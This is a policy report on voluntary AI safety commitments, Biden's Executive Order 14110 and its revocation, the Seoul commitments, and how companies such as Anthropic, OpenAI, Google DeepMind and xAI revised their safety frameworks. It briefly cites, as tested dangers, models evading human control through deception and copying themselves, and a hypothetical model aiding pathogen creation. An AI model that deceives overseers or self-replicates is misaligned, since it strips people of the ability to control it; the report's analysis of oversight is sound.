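The researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats or an empowered trust and safety team. They also found no full account of its model's limitations and no list of appropriate uses. The fifth point OpenAI missed was for helping citizens understand AI. It had set up a $2 million AI education fund with Microsoft, but the researchers decided that the fund covered what AI can do and not its limits or impact. No company got this point, though a more generous scorer might have given it to OpenAI.

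Anthropic came second with 80 per cent, followed by Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple was last with 13.3 per cent, or four indicators, though it had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while every other company had at least 15 months. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September 44.6 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

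Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of them at zero. This matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report these figures inconsistently. They sometimes credit Palantir automatically because, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23 per cent and lowers the number of zeros to ten. They accept that a company may have good reasons to keep the details of its security private.

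Much of the high average for watermarking comes from points awarded automatically. Eight companies each received four points, as many as Apple earned in total, for marking sound and images that their flagship models did not produce. Without those four indicators, Inflection's score would fall from 37 to 27 per cent.

All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the institute access to their models. Google and Microsoft would probably earn that point today for their May 2026 agreement with the Commerce Department.

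### What the scores leave out

The scores measure disclosure, so a company could score low without breaching a commitment. Salesforce scored zero for red-teaming despite reporting 19 internal exercises, because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Apart from their public reports, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence.

A high score does not prove good conduct either. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on documents about its o1 model. Earlier in 2024, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites, OpenAI had rushed internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, in one week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The researchers' rules excluded both the press report and GPT-4o. The researchers also gave Meta a point for protecting children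 because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Reviewers disagreed about whether OpenAI's bug bounty met the commitment, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Transformer reported in 2024 that the bounty excluded problems with OpenAI's models, contrary to the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both available points for the bounty, citing an OpenAI document from 2023.

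The scope clause also makes the scores harder to interpret. The researchers treated Phi-4, a small model, as Microsoft's flagship, but Microsoft may have had no duty to test it under the July wording.

It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but companies do that anyway to sell their products. To measure the commitments' effect, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that did not sign. The early signatories' higher scores might mean that the pledge worked, or that the White House had started with companies that already did most of what it asked. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

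### Three recommendations

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise about their goals and the evidence of completion. In the 2023 text, companies committed to "protecting children" without specifying from what, and to red-teaming without specifying how much would be enough.

They also want commitments tailored to each company. Palantir made the same promise about model weights as OpenAI. The September text recognises that companies have "different responsibilities" but does not assign any. The White House did better in 2024, when it obtained separate commitments against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to their platforms.

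Their remaining recommendation is that the public be able to verify compliance. The 2023 text provides for reports about models but not about the commitments. Each company could have published a report six months after signing, describing what it had done under each heading and whether signing had changed its behaviour. This would not have been a great burden, since Anthropic had already published a web page matching its commitments to its actions.

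All three changes would make a broken promise easier to see, but none would penalise a company for breaking one. Companies would also still be reporting on themselves. The White House had to persuade companies to sign, and the vagueness that Wang and colleagues criticise may be part of the reason that 16 did.

### A bridge to regulation

The Biden administration acknowledged that the commitments were not enough on their own. In July 2023 the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and wrote that managing AI's risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. An official told reporters that the president was preparing executive action with "more of a government role", according to The Washington Times (2023). In September the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

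Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a rule might work before writing it into law. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to ask for pledges in 2023, which the White House obtained within months.

However, the defence depends on what came next. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in CNAS (2023) that the administration's work on AI safety had consisted mostly of non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would require Congress. Biden's executive order, which the White House later described as building on the commitments, lasted only until January 2025, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. The commitments had no expiry date that might have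 forced the companies to renegotiate, and no stronger duties that would take effect if Congress failed to act.

Chris Painter of METR, who testified at Hawley's hearing in 2026, said two years earlier that voluntary testing could not be enough forever: "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

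## President Biden's 2023 executive order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, taking the government action that the White House had promised. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to the government. But Section 4.2 required some companies to report on their most powerful models. The order was in force for less than 15 months.

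### Where an executive order gets its force

An executive order can generally bind private companies only through a power that Congress has already granted. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how the US government could lawfully restrict dangerous AI, has a section headed "Authority Must Flow From Congress".

In the best-known case on this limit, from 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the seizure. The same limit applies to AI. In December 2025, Trump could order the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal them.

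Biden's order relied on two statutes to impose duties on companies. It required reports from developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed so that the president could secure supplies for national defence. It also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Under this second act, the Commerce Department was to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden explained these record-keeping duties to Congress in a message published as U.S. *House Document 118-75*.

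### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

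It would be hard to know before training whether a model met that description, so the order added thresholds based on computing power, which the Commerce Department could later change. The department proposed changes in September 2024. The table compares the order (Federal Register, 2023) with the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024).

| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
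|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, links faster than 100 gigabits a second, all in one data centre | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, links faster than 300 gigabits a second, no mention of a single data centre |

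An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The main threshold, 1 followed by 26 zeros, is about five times the number of operations that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A computing cluster just large enough to be covered by the order would need nearly 12 days to perform that many operations at its theoretical top speed, and longer in practice. The threshold is lower for models trained on biological data because of the worry that a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

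A developer above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training, including how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it guarded them, the results of red-teaming, and any steps it had taken to make the model safer. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they trained models.

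The order did not require anyone to carry out red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, was to produce guidance on it. Until then, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-copying. A developer that had run no such tests would have had nothing to report, while a more careful competitor might have had to send the government a long list of failures.

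### The proposed reporting rule

The order required the commerce secretary to impose these duties within 90 days. Under the proposed rule, companies would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, every quarter of large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any follow-up questions. A company that stopped this kind of work would still have had to confirm that it had stopped for seven more quarters.

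This was a small burden by the standards of American regulation. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. It also noted that the computing threshold was higher than the amount used for "all or virtually all models in use", so in the rule's first year officials would have learned more about models in preparation than about those already on sale.

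The bureau also proposed to collect more information than Biden's order had specified. Its proposal lists a fourth topic, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models or to national security risks, and attributes it to section 4.2 of the order, which lists only the other three. The addition would have been useful because it would have let officials ask about dangers that a developer's red team had overlooked, but it also made companies less certain about what they might have to disclose.

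### The penalty for withholding information

The order set no fine for a company that refused to report. The penalty came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code). It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the act. He can also inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. If someone refuses a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish them for contempt if they still refuse. The next section lets the government ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is breaking the law or about to.

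Under section 705, wilfully failing to provide required information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. Anthropic's reported 2025 revenue works out to $10,000 about every 70 seconds. Prison or contempt of court is more likely to worry an executive, although prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was deliberate.

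This is real enforcement, but the public would not have seen the reports. Section 705 forbids officials to publish information a company submits in confidence unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence.

### A model that fails its own tests

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect. In March, a developer plans an August training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold. It must notify the bureau by 15 April, because that notice covers everything planned until 15 October. The bureau sends questions on 1 May, and the developer answers by 31 May, describing its plans and security.

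Training ends in November. In December the developer's red team finds that the model can guide someone with no scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards often fail to prevent this. The developer wants to launch on 5 January anyway.

The rule did not require developers to report before release. The developer's answers to the October questions were due before the tests took place, and its next notice is due on 15 January. If the bureau sends questions that day, the answers are due on 14 February, 40 days after the launch. Officials could subpoena the results sooner, but they would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

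Suppose the developer volunteers the results in December. It has then done everything section 4.2 required. The order set no score that a model had to reach, and releasing a dangerous model was not a violation of the Defense Production Act, so the government could not get an injunction under the act on that ground. Officials could ask the developer to wait, and they could use what they had learned to prepare for an attack. The president could publish the results if he decided that national defence required it, which might embarrass the company into delaying the release but would not oblige it to.

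To stop the launch, the government would need a different legal power. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, considers another part of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can direct scarce materials and put some orders ahead of others. In theory, officials could reserve chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order developers that didn't to put other work first. The memo describes this as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No president has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War.

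Export controls have proved more practical. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic then disabled both for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the restrictions an escalation in the use of export controls. The department lifted them on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

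The power the department used in June 2026 did not come from Biden's order, and it governed foreign access rather than safety. It might also fail against the developer in the example if that developer published its weights for anyone to download. LawAI notes that the export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has made freely available.

### How far agencies carried out the order

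The Commerce Department began collecting information without waiting for a rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Within days it announced on social media that it had begun to require reports. It published so few details that, some months later, LawAI could not say what companies had to send.

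In July 2024 the White House reported that agencies had completed on time every task due within 270 days of the order. Many of these tasks consisted of writing a plan, a report or guidance, which an agency could do without any developer changing its practices. For example, NIST published its guide to managing the risks of generative AI that month, but companies could ignore it. Its guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models was still a draft when Biden left office.

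The department also proposed the reporting rule late, more than ten months after the order, and took comments until 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. It does not appear to have finalised the rule before Trump took office. Developers' only known reports under section 4.2 are therefore their answers to the survey.

### The claim that Biden exceeded his authority

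Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted that the order used a 73-year-old national security law to oversee a booming industry. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether this use of the law was legal. Mehra (2025) makes their case most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

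Mehra argues that the act's text shows Congress wrote it to ensure the supply of things the country needs for its defence. Its main powers let the president put defence contracts first, pay for new factories and stockpile materials. She also cites the act's history, in which Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry during the Korean War, Ford used it for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump and Biden used it to speed up vaccine production. In her view, presidents have already gone too far by treating disruptions at meat-processing plants and a shortage of baby formula as matters of national defence, and making software companies disclose their tests is even further from producing goods for defence.

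Mehra concedes that Biden "plausibly derived" his authority from section 705, which is about information and since 2003 has expressly covered studies of what American industry can do to support national defence. She argues that the order's aims were too broad, and quotes passages on labelling AI-generated content, discrimination and the displacement of workers. But those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 of the order has its own, narrower purpose of ensuring the availability of reliable AI, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, which the act includes in its definition of national defence.

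The Commerce Department explained the connection in more detail in its proposed rule. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and surveillance equipment already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The department said the government therefore has to know who is building such models, whether they work reliably and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. This argument fits the statute well, but similar reasoning could justify questioning almost any industry, since armies use most kinds of goods.

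LawAI considers two of the public objections "legally dubious": that the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. It takes the order's break with past practice more seriously. The bureau had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, whereas section 4.2 required companies to keep reporting indefinitely. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that unease about this power long predates the 2023 order.

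A court would probably have accepted the January 2024 survey. The order's opponents had a stronger case against the permanent quarterly reports and might have won. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it.

### The claim that the order was too weak

Other critics wanted the government to do more. In June 2024 the Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, urged the White House to consider risks beyond those the order covered and to use federal grants and contracts, the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers. Contracts are the most conventional of these tools. An agency could refuse to buy from a developer whose model had failed its tests, and a developer with large government sales might then delay a release. This would have little effect on a developer that sold mainly to the public.

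Most obviously, the order lacked a standard for models to pass and an official who could block a release. Biden could not have added these under section 705, which allows the government to collect information but not to license products. Had he tried, Mehra's objection would have been much stronger. LawAI concludes that existing laws would not support full oversight of frontier models, which it defines as tracking and licensing their hardware, creation and release. Such oversight would almost certainly require new legislation.

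Some lawyers think another part of the Defense Production Act, or emergency powers, might go further. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the act contains many separate powers, "some narrow and others potentially broad in scope". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered whether a president could make developers submit models for vetting. It dismissed emergency economic powers and the Communications Act of 1934 fairly quickly, but kept the Defense Production Act as a possible legal basis.

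The two criticisms are therefore compatible. Biden had a sound legal basis for asking questions, a weaker one for asking them every quarter indefinitely, and almost none for acting if the answers were bad. Critics who wanted a licensing system were right that the order did not create one, but only Congress could have created one with a secure legal basis.

### What the revocation changed

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order was 59th on a list of 78 revoked items in the Federal Register (2025). The opening statement of reasons in Trump's order covers diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation, but does not mention AI. Revocation required no vote in Congress, no public comment and no finding that the reports had been useless or harmful.

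The instruction to demand reports from developers lapsed at once. The proposed rule lost the order on which it was based and stalled before becoming final. Trump told his advisers to review what agencies had already done under the order, rather than cancelling all of it. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a new policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI. According to AILA, the American immigration lawyers' association, agencies had 180 days to identify earlier actions that conflicted with that policy, and were to suspend, revise or rescind them.

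This left some people unsure which rules applied. AILA could not tell whether policies that had eased visas for foreign AI experts would survive. In National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth was also unsure whether two final rules based partly on Biden's order would survive, one on exports of AI technology and one on software in health care. A final rule generally stays in force until the agency changes it, even if the president revokes the order that prompted it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule.

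Trump kept some of the system for managing the government's own use of AI. Akin's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that he gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The office issued replacements in April 2025.

The Defense Production Act survived too. Trump's revocation order states that it does not affect the authority that agencies have by law, and it left in place the 2012 order that delegates the section 705 power to the Commerce Department. On 21 January 2025 the department could still have sent the same survey to the same companies, with the same penalty for refusing to answer, but nobody was telling it to. The act was due to expire in September 2025, but Trump was still using it in October 2026, when he signed a determination on domestic petroleum production that is listed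 in Alston & Bird's *Executive Order, Action & Proclamation Task Force*. When he addressed frontier models again in June 2026, he gave agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's order but left developers' participation voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

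## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety policies

Sixteen companies made new promises to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, while American agencies were still carrying out Biden's order. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

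In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, the companies promised that "in the extreme" they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The White House commitments of 2023 had not obliged any company to hold back a dangerous model. The Seoul text also repeats most of the 2023 promises, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights.

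At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

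### A rule that each company writes for itself

Each company, rather than the two governments, was to set the thresholds in a safety policy published before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to explain at what point a risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep the risk below that point, and what it would do if it failed. The company should also give specific examples of intolerable risks, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Home governments could contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate".

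There were good reasons to leave this to the companies. They knew their models better than any official did, and nobody had an established method for measuring whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A threshold fixed by treaty in 2024 might have been out of date within a year.

But a company can change its own policy. The Seoul text allows for this, saying that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Suppose a company's policy forbids the release of any model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Its new model can do this, and its safeguards do not work reliably. Under the Seoul promise, the company must hold the model back. It could instead change the policy to forbid only models that can help create a new pathogen, publish a page of reasons, and release the model the next day. It would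 then have a good case that it had kept both its policy and the Seoul commitments, and the only consequence would be whatever criticism followed.

### Who published a policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety policies before the Seoul summit. Most of the others waited until the deadline was close. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list maintained by the evaluation nonprofit METR, had 11 policies shortly after the Paris summit, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. xAI's was a draft, which the company finalised in August 2025. Nvidia's policy brought the total to 12.

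According to METR, six signatories had still not published a safety policy by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy on AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no safety policy in the summer of 2026.

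The promise to publish a safety policy was the most precise of the Seoul commitments. It specified a document and a deadline, so anyone could tell if a company had missed it. But the commitments set no consequence for missing the deadline, and they made no official responsible for following up.

### How outsiders rate the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all 12 published policies. They scored each policy from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 (exemplary) on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Policies earned fewer points for the wording "we may consider" than for "we will". The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

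The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, uses a different method. For its July 2026 index, experts read evidence collected up to 3 June and graded nine companies from A to F on six subjects, including safety policies. SaferAI supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for that subject, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The table also includes the grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. A dash means the institute did not grade the company.

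| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
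| Cohere | 8% | – | – |

SaferAI's scores are low partly because its standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and point out that other industries had decades to develop such practices. They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best passage any of the 12 had written on each criterion. That is three times the median of 18 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others have already written. The third-place score of G42, an Emirati company, deserves some caution because SaferAI helped to write its policy.

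The policies score highest on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the 12 got at least 50 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because the policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Seoul commitments included setting thresholds that outsiders could check, so even the companies that published on time had arguably not kept that part of their promise.

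Responsibility for the final decision is often unclear too. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is uncertain who at Google DeepMind could halt a release over its executives' objections. OpenAI's board can, however, reverse management's decisions. Anthropic has a senior official responsible for its policy and promised outside reviews about once a year, but under the policy's 2025 version these covered only whether staff had followed the procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

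Grades like these reflect detail as well as firmness. Anthropic's grade rose between December and July, even though it dropped its best-known promise in that period and the reviewers criticised it for doing so. Z.ai and Alibaba had no safety policy in July but each got a D-, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

Neither method can establish whether companies keep their written commitments. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that writes detailed promises and then breaks them.

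### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google faced the best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one near the end of April.

In late August, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was among those who signed it. The signatories asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, to name the government bodies and outside experts who had tested each model, and to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it.

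This last request concerned Google's main excuse. In April the company had told TechCrunch that the March version was an experimental release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. After the letter, a spokesperson told Time that Google was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), rigorously checked its models.

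Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is at issue. In Seoul it promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and it maintained that it had done so. It also promised "public transparency" about how it was carrying out the commitments, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information. The text sets no deadline and does not mention a report for each model, so it is hard to call a model card that arrived three weeks late a breach. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. That promise fits the complaint better because it does not exempt experimental versions, although it also lacks a deadline.

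The parliamentarians had a stronger argument about the purpose of such reports. Millions of people could have used the model before anyone outside Google could read how it had performed in safety tests. A three-week delay makes a report much less useful if the danger is that a new model helps someone carry out an attack.

Nobody had the authority to settle the argument, because the British government had helped write the commitments without giving itself or anyone else the power to interpret them. Google's own safety policy would not have settled it either. According to Stelling and colleagues, the version they assessed in 2025 did not commit the company to publishing evaluation results.

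### Promises that became weaker

Two companies rewrote their policies while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, so the researchers could compare the versions line by line. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. The final version, from August, omits the commitment to outside testing and provides only that xAI "may" notify the authorities.

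The draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and the August version no longer contained them. The thresholds were never final, so xAI did not break a rule in force, and it may have had technical reasons for removing them. But removing them comes close to changing a threshold after a model has crossed it, which the Seoul text permits.

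Google DeepMind made its policy vaguer in the same year. One of its thresholds had covered models that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This leaves more to Google's judgement, whereas outsiders could have used figures to argue about whether a model met the old threshold.

Some of these changes may be improvements. A company that learns that a test measures the wrong thing, or that a numerical threshold is arbitrary, ought to revise its policy. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but complain that neither company gave reasons that would let outsiders tell whether a change corrected the policy or weakened it. The Seoul text had required both companies to explain such changes.

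### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first of these safety policies in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

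Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to stop. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now begins with recommendations for the whole industry and puts the company's commitments relating to competitors in an appendix. It also provides for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for safety work and regular "Risk Reports", some of which outside experts review.

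In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new measures would "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained the change to Time by saying he thought it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its rivals raced ahead.

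A pause by one company would protect the public only from that company's models. If Anthropic paused for six months, its customers could move to another developer within days, and the most capable models might then come from companies that took fewer precautions.

However, Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge. In a debate under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others adopted similar policies, it could have written that. The commenter also argued that the old policy was clear about when Anthropic would have to pause, even though Anthropic was free to change it. On this view, the pledge was specific enough to break, and its weakness was that Anthropic could withdraw it.

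Anthropic made the change openly, following the procedure agreed in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with the silence of xAI and Google DeepMind. It is less clear whether the new policy is compatible with the substance of the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed not to deploy a model that exceeds their thresholds for intolerable risk, with no exception for a company that is behind in a race. Anthropic could reply that the clause about evolving approaches also covers this promise. The wording supports that reading, which would mean the promise was open to revision from the start.

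The new policy has kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* shows four further versions by July 2026, compared with three revisions in the policy's first two years. Not all of the changes loosened it. In April, version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the trust can now request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, though a review cannot stop a release.

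### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's policy has a clause much like the footnote in Anthropic's old one. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

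OpenAI presents the clause as a response to changes at the frontier of AI. The reasoning is that if criminals can already get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, refusing to provide them may inconvenience legitimate users without preventing any attacks.

But the argument holds only if a second dangerous model adds no harm. The rival's model may be less reliable or available to far fewer people, and its developer may withdraw it or repair the safeguards a month later. OpenAI would have to estimate all this itself, under commercial pressure to reach a convenient answer. Outsiders could readily check only one of the four conditions, the public acknowledgement.

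Such clauses can also let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone without any company breaking its own policy. If one company weakens its safeguards against hacking, a second can follow while staying slightly stricter than the first, and a third can then cite both to justify weakening its own. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision likewise lets it weigh the extra risk of a release against the risk competitors' models already pose.

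The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built a lasting replacement.

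*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside critic, argued that OpenAI's 2025 policy was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. A developer could claim to comply whether it was 60 or 99 per cent confident.

Some laws now require developers to follow their own published policies, and companies have written separate documents to comply with these laws. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a "Frontier Governance Framework" for legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Separating the documents makes legal sense, but it may leave a company's most ambitious promises in the document it can most easily change.

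### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first, embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Seventeen days later both companies signed the White House accord, which also deals with outside audits.

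Evaluators working inside a developer could fix a weakness in the current system. Companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, and a model that can write code or run experiments may do damage during that period. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing one of its models only after "some period of broad internal use". Embedded evaluators could start earlier and would not have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

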